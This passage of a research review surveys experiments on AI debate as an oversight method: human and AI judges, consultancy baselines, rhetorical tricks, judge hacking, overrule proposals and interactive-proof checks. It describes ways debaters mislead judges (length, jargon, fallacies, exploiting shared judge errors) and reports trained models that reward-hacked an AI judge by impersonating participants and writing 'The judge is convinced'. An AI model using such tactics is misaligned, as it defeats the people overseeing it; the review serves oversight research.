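Across all rows combined, judges accepted the consultant's answer in 84% of sessions when it was right and in 63% when it was wrong. Only 39% had believed the wrong answer before they heard the consultant argue for it. This 63% false positive rate is close to the 65% that Wen and colleagues measured in one of their reading tests, although the tasks were very different.

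Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the judge began right and the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges stayed right 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. About 13% of the mainstream judges' initially correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance.

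The consultant also made judges more confident than they should have been. Rahman and colleagues scored each judge's stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so a developer would have done better to assume 50% every time than to rely on judges' confidence after consultancies.

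This is fairly strong evidence that hearing an opponent helps. But each person judged about nine debates and seven consultancies on average, so the 448 sessions of each type are not 448 independent judgements. The debaters also had relevant scientific sources to cite, which they would not have when debating an unsolved problem.

### Votes, confidence and discussion

Debate produced a larger gain in accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). This gain is hard to interpret because the judges started below 50%. If the debate had confused them and they had all guessed afterwards, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

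Another group, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it, provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but guessing would be unlikely to make 63% of about 127 people correct. Together, the two groups suggest that the debates led people towards the truth.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four people talked with a neutral coordinator for three to ten minutes. In a different version, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after this discussion, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

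Carro and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if groups had voted:

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method in the experiment with people, but it may not be better than simple majority voting. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, of which 47 were right after the debate with weighted voting and 45 with simple majority voting. Weighted voting was also ahead by two groups before the debate, so the debate improved both methods equally.

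Majority votes were not much more accurate than individual verdicts. In the data that Carro and colleagues pooled for a related test, 61.3% of individual verdicts after the debate were right. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 67% of the time. The votes fell short of this, but 72 groups are too few to tell whether the cause was shared mistakes or chance. The apparent jump of almost 20 points comes partly from the low starting point, since voting lowers accuracy when most people begin with the wrong answer.

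Keeping only verdicts in which judges stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left 27.6% of the verdicts. A developer could train on these confident verdicts and send the rest to experts. This would work only until debaters learned to make judges confident in wrong verdicts.

The same researchers also tested AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A plausible explanation is that these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debate but could still be misled by it.

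### Tricks that move verdicts

Liu and colleagues studied simple tricks. One side of the debate wrote at greater length, used technical jargon, argued with logical fallacies, or ordered its points to fix an early impression in the judge's mind. It could not invent evidence. The side using the trick sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes accused an innocent suspect.

On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two debaters would each win half the time without tricks, a debater who was the only one using a trick would win about 59% of the time.

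| Trick | Shift towards the side using it |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.1 points |
| Early impressions | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points |

None of these four results was significant by itself. Only about 80 people judged each kind of trick, so each estimate has roughly twice the margin of error of the combined one. The experiment supports the claim that such tricks work on average, but a developer could not use it to decide which one to guard against.

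Liu and colleagues selected the manipulated debates in a way that probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Six AI models judged every debate first, and a debate went into the experiment only if the trick won over at least one model and lost none. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version. This is less of a weakness in a study of manipulation, because training would also select whatever works on judges.

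A more serious limitation is that the opponent had no chance to expose the manipulation, which debate relies on opponents to do. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the other side's rebuttal still addressed the earlier, plainer argument. A real opponent could have told the judge that a long speech contained only one piece of evidence, or named the fallacy.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The gap could arise because two stories were easy and two were misleading. A first-speaker advantage would be a simpler explanation, since judges sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time in both pairs. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges can favour the second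 speaker, and had their debaters write simultaneously to avoid the problem. A developer can also show each debate in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% correctly named the side with the trick. Those judges had ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a debater may also have been readier to call that debater biased.

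Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. This gap may exist simply because careful people are more likely to mention physical evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to go through the evidence for each argument before they decide, but did not test whether this helps.

### Whether the three results conflict

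Debate can improve judgements on average and still be open to manipulation. If judges are right 60% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, a trick that shifts accuracy by 8.6 percentage points would lower that to about 51% when only the dishonest debater uses it, and raise it to about 69% when only the honest one does. Nobody tested what happens when both use tricks, though training two copies of a model to win would probably lead to that.

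Rahman and colleagues measured a gain of 6.9 points, less than the effect of a single trick in the detective debates. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed so much. People already have opinions about masks and vaccines, which can help them reject a bad argument or lead them to accept one. They know nothing about a fictional theft, and the researchers had deliberately paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed.

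The results on lay judges' final accuracy are harder to reconcile. After the debates, judges were right 70% of the time on COVID-19 claims, about 58% to 63% on unfamiliar technologies, and about 52% on detective stories. Starting beliefs explain part of this. Rahman's judges were right 63% of the time before the debates, whereas Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people with false beliefs. Rahman's judges could also ask questions, and their debaters cited sources. The detective study had no group that judged without a debate, so it is unclear whether debate made its judges more accurate.

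### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline because its adviser is wrong half the time, while a good model is right far more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore tested people with a model that gave its own answer. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked with it were right 69% of the time. Those who first read arguments for both possible answers, as in a one-round debate, were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides helped when the chatbot was wrong but had no clear advantage overall.

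The second study gave people much more time. According to the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so either group would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. But they would also have accepted every wrong answer, a false positive rate of 100%, so accuracy alone is a poor test of oversight.

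Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. In difficult subjects, this may be only because they didn't know where to look. Experts judged that 39% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find its mistakes.

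A debate opponent could help here by telling the judge where to look, but Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debate. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had outperformed this kind of open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Developers testing debate should therefore compare it with simply trusting the model, and look separately at the questions the model gets wrong.

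### Judge hacking

A debater can also win by finding questions that judges get wrong, which is called judge hacking. This is especially dangerous in recursive debates, in which debaters split a complex problem into simpler ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* that splitting a problem this way could let people judge problems too large to consider whole. The judge may have to decide only one small question at the end.

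Suppose an honest debater supports a true claim with 200 small steps, and people misjudge 1% of such steps. There is an 87% chance that they will misjudge at least one of the 200. An opponent who knows people's weaknesses can dispute that step and win. A dishonest debater can also build a false claim on a mistake that people reliably overlook. A judge with 99% accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore be much less accurate on the questions that debaters choose.

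In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (June 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues. The three argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk, because a debater would have to find a mistake that most jurors make instead of one that a single judge makes. They also predict that adding jurors will not help if the jurors share a bias.

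Carro and colleagues tested part of this with panels of AI judges, some of which they had instructed to hold a false belief. When all the judges were copies of one model, going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy. Discussion made them conform to the majority, and judges in a minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one:

| Minority judges who changed their answer during discussion | Began with the right answer | Began with the wrong answer |
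|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Diverse panels behaved better, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels came from five models and had different assigned personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. We also don't know whether human juries would behave the same way. The debaters argued for fixed statements and never searched for the jury's weak points, so the results provide little evidence about how juries would fare against a debater determined to manipulate them.

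Models can learn to manipulate an AI judge during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to solve mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. A model that argued alone learned to impersonate other participants and to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Kenton and colleagues report that adding an opponent reduced this cheating.

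Kenton and colleagues also used a weaker judge that could not solve the problems itself. Letting the first debater reply to the opponent raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached without the extra reply. But the weaker judge still became less reliable as training went on, at about the same rate as the stronger one.

An opponent helps only if the judge uses its objections to check the other side's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), switching from consultancy to debate reduced the errors of one family of AI judges by 7.4 points. For another judge, the switch reduced errors by only 1.2 points and left 92% of verdicts unchanged. That judge treated the critic as another source to defer to, as a person who cannot follow either side might.

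### Letting the opponent overrule the human

Irving has proposed a way to make debate tolerate some systematic human errors. In the version published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Alice tries to establish a claim, Bob tries to refute it, and a person answers the small questions the debate depends on. Irving assumes that people get at most a small fraction, ε, of questions wrong, but that nobody knows which ones.

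Bob may therefore choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with his own. If Alice's claim is false and depends on human mistakes, Bob can use these replacements to correct them.

Bob can also overrule right answers, so even an honest Alice needs a case that holds up without any set of answers of that size. Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice has one line of argument that depends on human answers about chemistry. If those questions make up 0.6% of all questions, Bob can overrule every answer and she loses. If she has a second line that depends on a different 0.6%, Bob would have to overrule 1.2% to block both, so she wins. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust in this way. Irving is less sure what happens when their ability is limited.

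The main difficulty is deciding which questions the error rate should cover. If it covers the questions people normally answer, 1% may be realistic, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards an odd subject that makes up less than 1% of those questions, and people might be wrong about all of it. Bob could also overrule every answer in such a debate, which would prevent Alice from establishing even a true claim.

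The other option is to count only the questions that come up in debates between trained systems. A developer can observe these directly, and Bob can then overrule only 1% of them. But the debaters may have chosen these questions because people get them wrong, so there is no good reason to expect people to be right about 99% of them.

A commenter on the proposal illustrates the first difficulty. To decide whether a particular computer program ever stops running, Alice may need the human's answers to a few questions about that program. These are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so Bob can overrule all of the answers. Alice then wins only if she can prove the claim without the human's help.

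Another objection is that nobody can measure ε on questions without gold labels. The reply in the discussion is that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little. That would make the system as cautious as it could be while still producing useful work, which may not be cautious enough.

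Bob's set of questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether he would overrule a given question. The developer resets Cliff after every answer so that he can't adapt to earlier ones. If ε is 1%, Cliff should overrule only about ten of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which human answers might matter in the debate, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

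### Small checks with known error rates

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method without an opponent. A person questions a single model, as in consultancy, but accepts its claim only after enough checks have succeeded, however eloquent its answers are.

Their example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at the same time, and picks one at random. The model has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, a random check will find a failure with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model outputs.

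People also make mistakes when they check. Let d be the smallest chance that a correctly performed check catches a false claim, and c the smallest chance that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − c × d

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. After each successful check, the organiser divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check. One failed check rejects the claim. To keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the organiser accepts a claim only when its score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation.

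The second bound concerns true claims, which can fail because the model answers badly or because the person makes a mistake. If a is the smallest chance that the model answers a question adequately, then over n checks

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)^n

More checks protect better against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. The table assumes that the model always answers adequately and that the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim.

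| Chance that a correct check catches a false claim | Chance that the person checks correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 62 | 4% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 50% | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |

The first row describes a schedule with 20 requirements, only one of which fails. Random checks are a bad choice there, because the organiser could go through the whole list in 20 checks instead of making 62 random ones. They are much more useful when any false claim must fail a large share of the possible checks, as is true of some mathematical claims. For example, to test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product will fail this check at least half the time.

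The organiser may also want to follow up something suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round still has a fixed probability of a random check. If that probability is one half, the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in a round halves, so the review takes roughly twice as long when each check has only a small chance of catching one.

Both bounds require an estimate of how reliably people perform the checks. The estimate has to hold for every answer the model might give, including one worded so that the organiser misreads a time. A model that learned to cause such mistakes would break the guarantee, and measuring the organiser's reliability with an honest model would not reveal the problem. The person must have a good chance of success at every check, whereas Irving's proposal allows for questions that people always get wrong, if they are few.

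Splitting a problem into small checks does not always make people reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. In their own simulations, Zhang and colleagues used one language model to check another, so nobody has yet measured how often people would make mistakes doing the same checks.
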